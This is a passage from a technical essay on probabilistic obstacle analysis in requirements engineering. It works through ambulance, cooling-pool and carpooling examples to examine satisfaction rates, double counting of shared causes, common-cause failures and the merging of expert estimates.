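0.90 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.995

The same answer follows because mobilisation at the station fails only if both channels fail, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

Common refinement patterns have simpler rules. Mobilisation splits into two cases, because 60% of allocated ambulances are at their station and the rest are on the road. For such a refinement by cases, with P(CS) as the probability of the first case, the rule is

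P(G) = P(CS) × P(SG₁) + [1 − P(CS)] × P(SG₂)

Each ambulance falls under exactly one case, so only the subgoal for that case matters to it. The parent's rate is therefore an average, weighted by how often each case arises:

0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.989

Both papers print 0.984 for this sum. It must be a slip, because their next result is correct only with 0.989.

The remaining two refinements follow the milestone pattern, and their rule is a plain product:

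P(G) = P(SG₁) × P(SG₂)

The ambulance has to reach the milestone and then get from the milestone to the target, so neither subgoal is enough without the other. Multiplying the rates for mobilisation and arrival gives the rate at which an allocated ambulance reaches the scene in time, and multiplying that by the rate for allocation gives the top goal:

0.989 × 0.9571 = 0.9466

0.98 × 0.9466 = 0.9277

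The top goal has a satisfaction rate of about 0.928, and the required rate is 0.95, so the violation severity is about 0.022. Out of every 1,000 callers, about 72 wait longer than 14 minutes, while the standard allows 50.

### Can a fast drive make up for a slow start?

The milestone rule multiplies the success rates of separate stages, which can underestimate the result because a quick stage can make up for a slow one. If allocation takes 70 seconds and the ambulance then reaches the patient in six minutes, the call easily meets the 14-minute goal, but the multiplication treats it as a failure because allocation was late. The general rule has terms for such calls, which the milestone rule sets to zero. This is correct when the service never allocates an ambulance, but not when it allocates one a little late.

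This could change whether the service in the example meets the standard. If every late allocation and mobilisation were only a few seconds late, the response would still be on time whenever the drive took no more than 11 minutes. The satisfaction rate would then be that of the last leaf goal, 0.957, and the service would meet the standard. The true rate lies between this extreme and the product, 0.928, but the model can't determine where, because a single probability for "allocated within 1 minute" doesn't show how long the other 2% of allocations take.

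Letier and van Lamsweerde's quality variables would answer the question, but with more work for the analyst. Their 2004 method is also meant for comparing alternative designs, whereas Cailliau and van Lamsweerde want to rank obstacles. Ranking can tolerate more error than a pass/fail verdict. But the milestone rule exaggerates some obstacles more than others, so a slow printer that delays an order by ten seconds can weigh as much as a breakdown that stops the ambulance.

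### Which obstacles break the standard?

When the top goal falls short of its required satisfaction rate, the service has to decide which obstacles to resolve. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call a combination of obstacles critical if it gives the goal a violation severity above zero. For each combination (there are eight for the three causes of late arrival), the analyst sets the probabilities of the other obstacles under study to zero and recalculates the goal's satisfaction rate.

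| Obstacles that can occur | Satisfaction rate of the top goal | Violation severity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 96.92% | −1.92 |
| Broken down | 96.44% | −1.44 |
| Lost | 95.10% | −0.10 |
| Stuck in traffic | 95.02% | −0.02 |
| Lost, broken down | 94.62% | 0.38 |
| Stuck in traffic, broken down | 94.55% | 0.45 |
| Lost, stuck in traffic | 93.23% | 1.77 |
| All three | 92.77% | 2.23 |

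These rates follow from the inputs above. The papers' rates for the three pairs are up to 0.03 points lower, which doesn't affect the order.

Even with none of the three obstacles, the service misses 3.08% of calls, because allocation and mobilisation sometimes fail. The standard allows 5%, which leaves 1.92 percentage points for the obstacles. Any two of them together use up this margin, though no single one does. "Lost" with "stuck in traffic" is by far the worst pair, and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde conclude that the service should resolve it first.

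The table shows that managers have more choice than this advice suggests. Eliminating any two of the three obstacles is enough, but eliminating only one is not, because the two that remain are always critical. Eliminating "lost" and "stuck in traffic" leaves the largest margin, with a satisfaction rate of 96.44%. If traffic is hard to address, the service could deal with navigation and breakdowns instead and still narrowly meet the target, at 95.02%.

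The pass would be very narrow. If 2.1% of mobilised ambulances got stuck in traffic, instead of 2%, the rate with that obstacle alone would be 94.93%, making it critical on its own. With the misprinted 0.984, "lost" and "stuck in traffic" would each have broken the standard alone. The finding that no single obstacle is critical therefore depends on differences much smaller than the likely error in the estimated inputs. The low ranking of breakdowns is more reliable, because they would have to become almost four times as common to do as much damage as traffic.

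Whether an obstacle is critical also depends on the rest of the model. If allocation and mobilisation never failed, the service could face all three obstacles and still reach 95.7% of callers in time. Improving the control room can therefore make an obstacle such as a traffic jam acceptable.

How often an obstacle occurs is a poor guide to the harm it does. An unfamiliar area is the most common leaf obstacle in the tree, at 20%, but it has no effect on the top goal as long as the navigation works. Traffic jams occur a tenth as often, yet they lower the top goal's satisfaction rate by almost two percentage points. In the tree, an ambulance gets lost only when the area is unfamiliar and the navigation fails, so the service can cheaply reduce the number of lost ambulances by repairing the navigation devices, without improving its crews' knowledge of the city. Halving the devices' failure rate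 halves the number of lost ambulances.

Checking every combination of leaf obstacles soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each additional obstacle. Ten obstacles have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Cailliau recommends starting with single obstacles, resolving the critical ones, and then checking pairs, and larger groups only if necessary. His example is a system that supplies cooling water to a pool of spent nuclear fuel, with 14 leaf obstacles and a required satisfaction rate of 0.99. Three obstacles are critical on their own: a mechanical failure of the pump, a battery failure and a failure of the power cables. Of the 91 possible pairs, 39 are critical, but 36 of them include at least one of those three obstacles. The other three pairs each combine an electrical failure of the pump with a fault in the alarm or the valve.

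When a system has several top goals, analysts weight the violation severity of each goal by its priority before ranking the combinations. Even if the probabilities come from measurements, these weights are a matter of opinion, like those that Letier and van Lamsweerde criticised in scoring methods.

### All obstacles at once, or one at a time

The calculation that produced 0.928 is a global impact analysis, which uses the estimated probabilities of all obstacles at once. Local impact analysis considers one problem at a time and assumes that everything else works perfectly. In the 2012 paper, this means that one leaf goal keeps its calculated rate and all the others have a rate of 1.

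Applied to the ambulance example, local analysis gives these results for the top goal:

| Only imperfect leaf goal | Satisfaction rate of the top goal |
|---|---|
| Arrival within 11 minutes | 0.957 |
| Allocation within 1 minute | 0.98 |
| Mobilisation on the road | 0.992 |
| Mobilisation by telephone | 1 |
| Mobilisation by fax | 1 |

Every row passes the 95% standard, but the whole system fails it. Several tolerable problems can add up to an intolerable one, so only global analysis can establish whether a design is good enough. Local analysis also hides problems in any component with a backup. The fax in the last row has the lowest satisfaction rate of any leaf goal, 0.90, but it appears harmless in local analysis, where the telephone is assumed always to work.

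Cailliau's thesis analyses one leaf obstacle at a time instead, setting the probability of all other leaf obstacles to zero. This works better for choosing what to fix, because one obstacle can threaten several leaf goals, and an analysis by leaf goal would split its effect between them. If "stuck in traffic" were the only obstacle, the ambulance service would reach 98.04% of callers in time. The table of eight combinations gives 95.02% for the same obstacle because it also includes failures in allocation and mobilisation. The thesis and the table both use the word "critical", but a much smaller effect is enough to make an obstacle critical in the table.

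A manager with money for one repair can also use the table to work out how much that repair would help while all the other problems continue, by starting from the bottom row and removing one obstacle. Eliminating traffic jams would raise the satisfaction rate from 92.77% to 94.62%, a gain of 1.85 points. Eliminating lost ambulances would raise it by 1.78 points, and eliminating breakdowns by 0.46.

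### The lowest probability over all states

Counting the possible behaviours that satisfy a goal works in a small example, but not as a general definition of its satisfaction rate, because a system may have infinitely many behaviours and they are rarely equally likely. If a crew mobilises in three of four possible behaviours, but the fourth happens only once in 10,000 allocations, counting gives a satisfaction rate of 0.75 when the actual rate is 0.9999.

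Cailliau solves this in his thesis by assuming that a Markov chain describes the system. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one to another, and these probabilities depend only on the current state. For any state, the chain determines the probability that the system's behavior from then on will satisfy a given formula. Cailliau calls this the state probability. The chain gives the probabilities an exact meaning, but the analyst doesn't have to build it.

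Cailliau's second change, which has larger consequences, is to define a goal's satisfaction rate as the lowest state probability over all possible states of the system. In his example, the goal is that an alarm goes off within 5 minutes when the water level is low. The probability of satisfying this goal is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the system's three states, so its satisfaction rate is 0.1. For obstacles he takes the highest state probability, so an obstacle with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a rate of 0.9. He chooses these definitions to be cautious, since a threshold that holds in the worst state holds in all of them.

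The definition changed before the thesis. *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2015), which extended the method to uncertain estimates, still uses the old definition. *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2017) introduced the new one to measure satisfaction rates while a system runs. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde write that their monitoring technique, which keeps a separate count for each state it observes, needs a definition based on states. The new definition also removes a mismatch in the 2012 paper, which defines the satisfaction rate as a share of behaviours but writes the requirement as a PCTL formula that has to hold in every state.

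But the ORCON standard asks for 95% of calls, which is an average over calls. The two definitions can therefore disagree about whether a service meets it. Suppose that 90% of calls come in during ordinary hours, when the service reaches 97% of callers in time, and 10% come in on busy nights, when it reaches 80%. The share of timely responses is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.953

The service passes under the old definition, with a violation severity of −0.003. Under the new one, its satisfaction rate is 0.80 and its violation severity is 0.15, which is a serious failure. The reverse cannot happen. A service that passes in its worst state also passes on average, because an average is never below its lowest component.

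A good argument for the stricter reading is that someone who calls on a busy night has a one in five chance of waiting too long, and the service's excellent record on quiet mornings doesn't help them.

The lowest state probability, however, does not account for how often each state occurs. A flood, power cut and staff shortage that coincide once in twenty years would count as much as an ordinary Friday evening. Cailliau acknowledges that his definition leaves out the time spent in each state, which he says would be hard to estimate before the system exists. The result also depends on how finely the modeller distinguishes states. If the modeller splits "busy night" into icy and dry nights, with 70% and 82% of callers reached in time, the satisfaction rate drops from 0.80 to 0.70, although the service has not changed.

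Cailliau points out that a goal requiring something to remain true will often have a satisfaction rate of zero. If the goal is to keep water above a minimum level, a single possible state in which the water is too low makes the rate zero. He suggests adding a time limit, so that the goal requires the level to stay above the minimum for the next 30 minutes. The probability is still zero in a state where the water is already low, so the goal also needs a condition that excludes such states, for example "if the level is above the minimum now".

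Cailliau's formulas don't fully match the new definition either. The thesis keeps the rule for refinement by cases, which takes a weighted average. If being at the station and being on the road are different states of the system, the satisfaction rate should be the lowest probability of mobilisation, which is 0.98 for ambulances on the road. The rule gives the average, 0.989, which is too high. The rules that multiply probabilities can give a rate that is too low. Traffic jams may be most likely at rush hour and lost crews most likely at night. Combining the highest probability of each obstacle then gives a lower satisfaction rate than the service would have at any actual hour, because the two peaks happen at different times.

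The estimates that go into the calculation are usually averages as well. When Cailliau asked ambulance staff in Brussels about obstacles, they said how many times each one occurred in a given number of interventions, without distinguishing between states of the system. An analyst can't calculate a worst-case figure from such estimates, whichever definition they adopt. In the thesis, Cailliau lists average and time-weighted state probabilities as alternatives to explore, along with goals that should hold "95% of the time". For a standard like ORCON, the analyst would have to weight each state by the number of calls that come in during it, since emergencies don't arrive evenly over the day.

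## What goes wrong when obstacles share a cause?

In Cailliau's example of a pool of spent nuclear fuel, the pool gets fresh cooling water only if a valve opens and a pump starts. Both need electricity. Suppose the power is off for 4% of requests for water and nothing else ever goes wrong. The valve opens on 96% of requests, the pump starts on the same 96%, and the pool gets its water 96% of the time. The rule that multiplies the rates of two necessary subgoals gives a lower figure:

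0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216

Out of 1,000 requests, 40 fail, but multiplying the probabilities gives about 78 failures because it counts each power cut twice, once against the valve and once against the pump.

Multiplying the subgoals' probabilities is generally correct only if the subgoals are statistically independent, meaning that meeting one doesn't change the probability of meeting the other. In 2013, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde offered a proof that the subgoals in every complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent.

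### A proof about a different kind of independence

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde define two goals as dependent if every behaviour that satisfies one also satisfies the other, or if every such behaviour violates the other. Their proof rules out both cases for subgoals of the same parent. If satisfying the first subgoal always satisfied the second, the first would be enough to satisfy the parent goal, and the refinement would not be minimal. If satisfying the first always violated the second, no behaviour could satisfy both, and the refinement would not be consistent.

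The argument works for that definition. The mistake is to treat the definition as equivalent to statistical independence, which Cailliau and van Lamsweerde write as P(G₁ | G₂) = P(G₁ | ¬G₂) = P(G₁). Ruling out "always" and "never" leaves everything in between. For example, 100 requests for water might turn out like this:

| | Pump starts | Pump does not start |
|---|---|---|
| Valve opens | 94 | 1 |
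| Valve does not open | 1 | 4 |

The refinement is consistent, because both devices work on 94 of the 100 requests. It is minimal, because each device sometimes works without the other, and the pool then gets no water. The pump starts on 99% of the requests for which the valve opens but on only 20% of the others. Multiplying the two devices' success rates, 0.95 each, therefore gives 0.9025, which is lower than the true rate of 0.94.

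Cailliau's thesis no longer contains the proposition. He writes that independence between goals is difficult to guarantee, and gives a counterexample in which the pump and the valve share a power supply.

Milestone refinements, which make up much of the ambulance model, are partly protected from errors due to shared causes. The satisfaction rate for timely arrival counts only mobilised ambulances, so multiplying it by the mobilisation rate gives the share of ambulances that pass both stages, even if the stages are not independent. But the analyst has to measure the arrival rate among mobilised ambulances, and an expert's estimate for ambulances in general may differ.

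### Backups that fail together

When a goal needs every one of its subgoals, a shared cause makes their failures coincide, so multiplying the subgoals' satisfaction rates gives an estimate for the goal that is too low. When the subgoals are backups for one another, treating their failures as independent gives an estimate that is too high, which is more dangerous.

In the ambulance example, the fax fails for 10% of orders and the telephone for 5%. If these failures are independent, both channels fail for only 0.5% of orders. But if 2% of orders come during a power cut that disables both channels, and the 10% and 5% already include these orders, both fail for 2.2% of orders, more than four times as many. The satisfaction rate of the 14-minute goal then falls from 0.928 to 0.918.

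Letier and van Lamsweerde found a fault of this kind in their own design for the mine with a pump and a water alarm. The pump should start when the water is high, and the alarm should warn the miners if the pump fails. Both relied on the same water sensor, so a broken sensor would leave the pump off and the alarm silent, which they call disastrous for the goal of having no miner inside a flooded mine. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the pump and the alarm each fail once in 100 times for unrelated reasons, both fail once in 10,000. If half of each device's failures come from the sensor, both fail about once in 200.

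They noticed the sensor because their equations require the quality variables at the bottom of the model to be independent. When two variables depend on a third, the analyst has to break them down further until the remaining ones are independent. In this case, they corrected a number and also found that the mine needed a second sensor or some other design change.

### Counting each obstacle once

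Cailliau's repair postpones the arithmetic until the analyst has a list of everything that can defeat the goal. The entries in this list are obstruction sets, which are minimal combinations of leaf obstacles that together defeat it. The analyst, or a program, collects them from the bottom of the model upwards:

- A leaf obstacle has one set, which contains only itself.
- An OR-refined obstacle takes all the sets of its subobstacles.
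- An AND-refined obstacle combines each set of one subobstacle with each set of the other.
- A leaf goal takes the sets of its root obstacle, and a parent goal takes all the sets of its subgoals.

For example, the pump's motor fails to start if the pump has a mechanical or an electrical failure, if the power cables fail, if the backup battery fails, or if the primary power supply and the diesel generator are both down. There are therefore five obstruction sets, four with one obstacle and one with two. If the valve depends on the same power supply, its obstruction sets for a loss of power are already in the list, so adding them again doesn't change it.

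The next step is to turn the list into a binary decision diagram. Each node represents one leaf obstacle and has two branches, one for when the obstacle occurs and one for when it does not. Every path ends at 1 if the obstacles along it defeat the goal, and at 0 if they don't. No path passes through the same obstacle twice, which prevents double counting.

Finally, the program works back from the ends of the diagram to its first node. If p is the probability of the obstacle at a node, then

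value of node = p × (value if it occurs) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not)

Cailliau's estimates for the pump give these values, which the program calculates without rounding in between:

| Leaf obstacle | Probability | Calculation | Value of node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump: electrical failure | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 | 0.010 |
| Pump: mechanical failure | 0.14 | 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.010 | 0.149 |
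| Battery failure | 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.149 | 0.166 |
| Cable failure | 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Primary supply down | 0.05 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.182 | 0.223 |
| Diesel generator failure | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.223 + 0.99 × 0.182 | 0.183 |

The diagram starts at the diesel generator. If the generator works, the branch goes straight to the cables, because the state of the primary supply doesn't matter. The value of the first node, 0.183, is the probability that the goal fails, so the pump starts on 81.7% of requests.

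No obstacle appears twice in this example, so the older formulas also give 81.7%. The two methods give different results once the valve is added to the model. The estimates above imply that power fails on 4.0% of requests. If the valve fails only when the power does, the older formulas multiply the two devices' probabilities of working and give 0.817 × 0.960 = 0.785. The diagram still gives 0.817, because every power failure that stops the valve also stops the pump.

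The diagram takes longer to prepare but is much faster to reuse. On a random model with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles, Cailliau's program took 18 seconds with the diagram and 13 with the formulas. It could then recalculate the result from the diagram in 5 milliseconds, which helps when the estimates change often.

### Cut sets and what the diagram leaves out

Most of this is familiar from fault tree analysis, where a cut set is a combination of basic events that brings down a system, and decision diagrams are a standard tool for finding cut sets. The main difference, according to Cailliau, is that a fault tree stops at the failure it analyses, while obstruction sets continue through the goal model to the high-level goals. The nodes in his models are also statements with a formal meaning, so an analyst can check that one follows from another, whereas a fault tree links event names. The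 group knew of the remedy eight years before it published the formulas that double-count. In 2004, Letier and van Lamsweerde pointed out that their yes/no quality variables form a fault tree and that analysts could calculate them from cut sets.

The decision diagram can't represent obstacles that only sometimes defeat a goal. In the ambulance example, a traffic jam makes the ambulance late in 98% of cases, but in the diagram it always does. This simplification matters little here, lowering the top goal's satisfaction rate from 0.928 to 0.926. It would matter more for a broken navigation device that gets a driver lost only 30% of the time. An analyst can work around this by adding a second leaf obstacle, "gets lost when the device is broken", with a probability of 30%, and requiring both obstacles to occur for the driver to get lost.

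Backups also need separate treatment, because a parent goal takes all the sets of its subgoals and so fails if any subgoal fails. For the fax and the telephone, this rule would give a satisfaction rate of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, but the correct rate is 0.995 if their failures are unrelated. The analyst has to replace the two subgoals with one whose obstacle is the failure of both channels. Cailliau acknowledges a similar loss of accuracy for refinements by cases. He still generally prefers the diagram, and would use the formulas only for one-off calculations on models where no two goals share an obstacle.

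### Can a driver get lost twice?

Double counting affected the main published test of the 2013 method, a model of a carpooling service that should serve 95% of ride requests. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde considered 63 leaf obstacles one at a time and found six that were critical on their own. "Driver got lost" ranked first, ahead of traffic jams, although they estimated jams were more common.

Getting lost came first because it threatens two leaf goals: the driver has to reach the pickup point and later the drop-off point. Multiplying gives 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.884, which is 6.6 percentage points below the required rate. The other published severities also fit a whole number of counts:

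| Leaf obstacle | Probability | Times counted | Published severity | Severity if counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver got lost | 6% | 2 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Stuck in traffic jam | 10% | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ride request cancelled | 3% | 3 | 3.7 | −2.0 |
| Wrong contact information | 7% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Passenger late at pickup point | 6% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Departure point confused | 3% | 2 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

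The last column and the numbers of counts are calculated from the published figures. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde report neither, but they do name the two goals that a lost driver threatens.

With single counting, traffic jams move to the top, getting lost drops to a tie for third place, and two of the six critical obstacles are no longer critical. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also list the 20 worst pairs that contain none of those six obstacles, and none of these pairs remains critical. If each of the 63 obstacles can ruin a ride by itself, counting each once raises the satisfaction rate from the published 28% to about 39%. Both rates are so far below 95% that the conclusion about the service doesn't change, but a manager who followed the published ranking might have fixed the wrong problem first.

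The published ranking could still be right. A driver can get lost on the way to the passenger and again on the way to the destination. If the risk is 6% on each leg, and getting lost on one doesn't change the risk on the other, then 0.884 is the correct rate. Likewise, the driver and the passenger might each enter the wrong departure point. A passenger cancelling the same request three times is harder to explain, unless the 3% is a separate risk at each of three stages.

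To settle this, the modeler has to specify whether the 6% applies to whole rides or to single legs. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde based the estimates on their own and their colleagues' carpooling experience. If someone remembers getting lost on six rides out of 100, the figure is for whole rides, and the model should include it once. If the figure is for a single leg, the model needs two obstacles, one per leg, and the modeler has to specify whether they are related.

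Cailliau's later version of the model partly addresses this problem. It includes a 20% chance that the navigation device is broken. If it is, the chance of getting lost is 30% before the pickup and 20% after it. Traffic jams now rank first, with a severity of 5 points. The broken device and getting lost before the pickup form a critical pair with a severity of 1 point.

But the same broken device can spoil either leg. The driver completes both without getting lost if the device works, or if it is broken and the driver manages anyway:

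0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.912

Getting lost therefore has a total severity of 3.8 points, second only to traffic jams. Treating the two legs as unrelated would give 4.8. Cailliau's ranking omits the 3.8 figure because all three leaf obstacles are needed to produce it, and his search skips larger combinations that contain a critical pair.

### Different obstacles, same bad weather

A decision diagram prevents double counting only when the shared cause is in the model. It still treats all leaf obstacles as independent, although bad weather can cause both traffic jams and breakdowns.

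Assuming independence causes only a tiny error for these two obstacles. Suppose the weather is bad for 10% of calls. Jams then stop 11% of ambulances, compared with 1% in good weather, and breakdowns stop 3.2%, compared with 0.2%. The overall rates are still 2% and 0.5%, as in the ambulance example. An ambulance avoids both obstacles 97.54% of the time, while the assumption of independence gives 97.51%. Either obstacle is enough to delay the ambulance, so having both does no extra harm.

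Correlation matters far more when a failure requires two obstacles together, such as an unfamiliar area (20%) and a navigation device that isn't working (10%). Suppose the devices fail in 30% of unfamiliar areas, perhaps because reception is poor there, and in 5% of familiar ones. The overall failure rate is still 10%, but the two obstacles coincide for 6% of ambulances instead of 2%. The satisfaction rate of the 14-minute goal falls from 92.8% to 89.2%, even though none of the estimates for the leaf obstacles has changed.

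Cailliau and van Lamsweerde suggested replacing two dependent obstacles with three independent ones: only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. But no two of these can occur together, so they are strongly dependent, as Cailliau later noted about mutually exclusive obstacles in general. If their probabilities are 30%, 30% and 20%, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum, 80%, but the formula for OR-refinements gives 61%. This approach would also need 16,383 estimates for the 14 leaf obstacles of the cooling system.

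### How reliability engineers handle common causes

Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure, and their usual tool for it is the beta factor. As *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains, the method splits the failure rate λ of each component in a redundant group into independent failures and events that bring down the whole group:

λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf, and β = λ_ccf / λ

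The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with other components. It is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems.

Even a small beta factor can account for most joint failures. Suppose two backup pumps each fail on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 0.01% of demands. With a beta factor of 0.1, a shared cause stops both on 0.1% of demands, and separate failures coincide on another 0.008%. The pair then fails about eleven times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Reducing only the pumps' separate failures would barely help.

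The beta factor often comes from judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a scoring method for control systems in nuclear power plants. Assessors grade the system from A to E on eight criteria, add up the scores and divide by 51,000. Straight As, the worst result, give a beta factor of 0.3, and straight Es give 0.001. This is more systematic than a guess, but the probability of losing both pumps could be anywhere from 0.011% to 0.3%, depending on the grades.

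For larger groups, the alpha-factor model records what fraction of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that the model's advantage is that it separates a component's total failure rate, which engineers usually know a lot about, from these fractions (the alpha factors), which they usually know very little about. Goal models have the same imbalance. An ambulance service may have good records of how often its navigation devices fail, but none of how often they fail in unfamiliar areas.

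A third approach, which models shocks, fits bad weather best. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) applies it to a group of four emergency diesel generators. A lethal shock disables the whole group, while a non-lethal one gives each generator some probability of failing. In a goal model, an analyst could treat bad weather as a non-lethal shock by adding it as a leaf obstacle and splitting both "stuck in traffic" and breakdowns into cases caused by bad weather and cases with other causes. A decision diagram could then calculate the result correctly.

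Adding shared causes to the model works only for causes that someone has thought of. Each added cause also doubles the number of estimates analysts need for the obstacles it affects, because they have to estimate how often each obstacle occurs with the cause and without it. A beta factor also covers unknown causes, but engineers developed it for redundant components, and an unfamiliar area and a faulty navigation device are not copies of the same part. Dynamic fault trees extend fault trees so that one event can trigger others and the order of events can matter. Cailliau lists the lack of such features as a limitation of his method and leaves open how analysts should model obstacles that depend heavily on one another.

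## Where do the probabilities come from, and how are they corrected in operation?

Every calculation so far started from a probability for each leaf obstacle, such as 10% for a navigation device that isn't working. Analysts can get these numbers from records, device data sheets or people who know the system. Once the system is running, software can count how often the obstacles occur and replace the estimates.

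Records are the most direct source. If an ambulance service logs every cancelled mobilisation, an analyst can estimate the probability of cancellation by dividing the cancellations by the mobilisations. But staff log only some obstacles, and old records may describe equipment the service has since replaced. When Cailliau and van Lamsweerde studied the Brussels ambulance service, they found only partial records of the obstacles in their model.

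Data sheets and reliability databases for devices often give the average time between failures, which the analyst has to convert into a probability per call. For example, a radio terminal that runs for 1,000 hours on average and then takes 50 hours to repair is out of order for 50 of every 1,050 hours, or 4.8% of the time. The manufacturer can supply the average running time, but the repair time depends on the service's own workshop.

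Experts estimate the missing probabilities. Cailliau recommends choosing experts who draw on different sources of knowledge and training them to read the model. Besides giving estimates, they may suggest changes to the model. The analyst should keep the experts' raw figures so that other experts can check them later.

Renzo Degiovanni and colleagues use no estimates in *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment Based on Model Counting* (2018). Their method looks for situations in which goals conflict. A program takes the goals and domain properties in temporal logic and counts the behaviours, up to a fixed length, that contain the conflict. The method rates a conflict as more likely when a larger share of the possible behaviours contains it.

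Counting treats all behaviours as equally likely, as does the 2012 definition of the satisfaction rate. Suppose a radio can be up or down at each of three moments. There are eight possible behaviours, and the radio is down at least once in seven of them, or 87.5%. If the radio is down 1% of the time, independently at each moment, the probability that it is down at least once is about 3%. Counting can help a team rank conflicts when the team doesn't know how often they occur, but it can't establish whether a service meets a 95% standard.

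### Merging several experts' figures

In an example from Cailliau's thesis, one expert estimates the probability of a power cable failure at 0.3 and another at 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 0.20, and their geometric mean, √(0.3 × 0.1), is 0.17. Both are special cases of one formula:

merged estimate = (w₁p₁ʳ + w₂p₂ʳ)^(1/r)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the estimates, and w₁ and w₂ are the experts' weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights, r = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the result approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. The result approaches the higher estimate when r is very large and positive, and the lower estimate when r is very large and negative.

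Each mean has a property that the other lacks. Suppose two experts agree about a pair of obstacles taken together but disagree about each one:

| | First expert | Second expert | Using arithmetic means | Using geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle X | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.141 |
| Obstacle Y | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.141 |
| X or Y, if they never coincide | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.283 |
| X and Y, if they are independent | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0225 | 0.02 |

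The arithmetic mean preserves the experts' agreement when the analyst adds probabilities, and the geometric mean preserves it when the analyst multiplies them. Obstacle trees need both operations, so neither mean is always right. The resulting discrepancies are small compared with the gap between 0.3 and 0.1. A bigger problem is that the geometric mean becomes zero if any expert answers zero.

Neither mean can remove an error that all the experts share. In Brussels, five paramedics estimated how often an allocated ambulance is not at its station. Their most likely values were 30%, 40%, 15%, 40% and 4%, while the statistics gave 50%. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 26% and the geometric mean is 20%. (For confidentiality, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde published "fictitious but realistic" figures for this study.)

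### Ranges instead of single numbers

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde distinguish physical uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. When a pump fails on 14% of requests, the uncertainty is physical, and a better pump would fail less often. Knowledge uncertainty arises when nobody knows whether the figure is 10% or 30%, which more data would help settle without changing the pump. Their 2015 extension handles knowledge uncertainty by letting experts give ranges.

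Each expert gives three figures for a leaf obstacle. For a mechanical failure of the pump, these might be 10%, 15% and 30%. They would mean that the expert thinks there is a 10% chance that the true failure rate is below 10%, a 50% chance that it is below 15%, and a 90% chance that it is below 30%.

Because some experts judge better than others, the analyst also tests them on calibration variables, which are related quantities with known values. In one example, a temperature sensor has a known failure rate of 4.4%. The first expert's range for it runs from 2.3% to 2.8%, and the second expert's from 4.1% to 5.2%. A method by Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgement, turns such results into weights. The calibration score is higher when an expert's ranges fit the known values, and the information score is higher when the ranges are narrow. The published weights are the product of the two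 scores, scaled to add up to 1:

| | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9305 | 0.4216 | 0.392 | 0.45 |
| Second expert | 1 | 0.4740 | 0.474 | 0.55 |

The first expert keeps 45% of the weight even though the sensor's failure rate fell outside their range. The example has only three calibration variables, which is too few to tell whether an expert has poor judgment or was unlucky.

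Mendel and Sheridan's alternative uses Bayes' theorem to estimate each expert's bias from the calibration variables and correct for it. In the Brussels case, no weighted average of the paramedics' most likely values can exceed 40%, so weighting alone cannot reach the recorded 50%, but correcting a shared bias could. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave open which method works better.

The next step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

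1. Draw a probability for each leaf obstacle from its merged range, so that likely values come up more often.
2. Calculate the top goal's satisfaction rate from these probabilities, using the decision diagram.
3. Repeat, and collect the results into a distribution.

A million rounds took less than five seconds on Cailliau's ambulance model.

Two measures summarise the distribution. The violation uncertainty is the share of results below the required satisfaction rate. The uncertainty spread measures how far below they are:

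uncertainty spread = √( Σ (required rate − xᵢ)² / k )

The sum covers only the k results xᵢ that fall below the required rate. For example, if the required rate is 0.95 and five rounds give 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97, two of the five results are too low, so the violation uncertainty is 40%. Those two miss the required rate by 0.03 and 0.01, so the spread is √(0.0010 / 2) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

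### A fire alarm and five paramedics

The 2015 paper's main example is a fire alarm system. Its top goal requires people to evacuate the building in time in at least 98% of fires. The simulation produces satisfaction rates between 80% and 90%, all below the required 98%, so the violation uncertainty is 100%. The paper gives the spread as 0.16 in one place and 0.15 in another.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde then took the 13 leaf obstacles one at a time. Six of them were certain not to break the 98% target on their own. These are the other seven:

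| Obstacle | Violation uncertainty | Spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong smoke notification | 100% | 1.96 |
| Smoke detector broken | 100% | 0.76 |
| Battery out of service | 100% | 0.58 |
| Fire detection delayed | 69% | 0.91 |
| Notification of fire control centre delayed | 67% | 0.90 |
| Network down | 62% | 1.19 |
| Smoke noticed too late | 16% | 0.03 |

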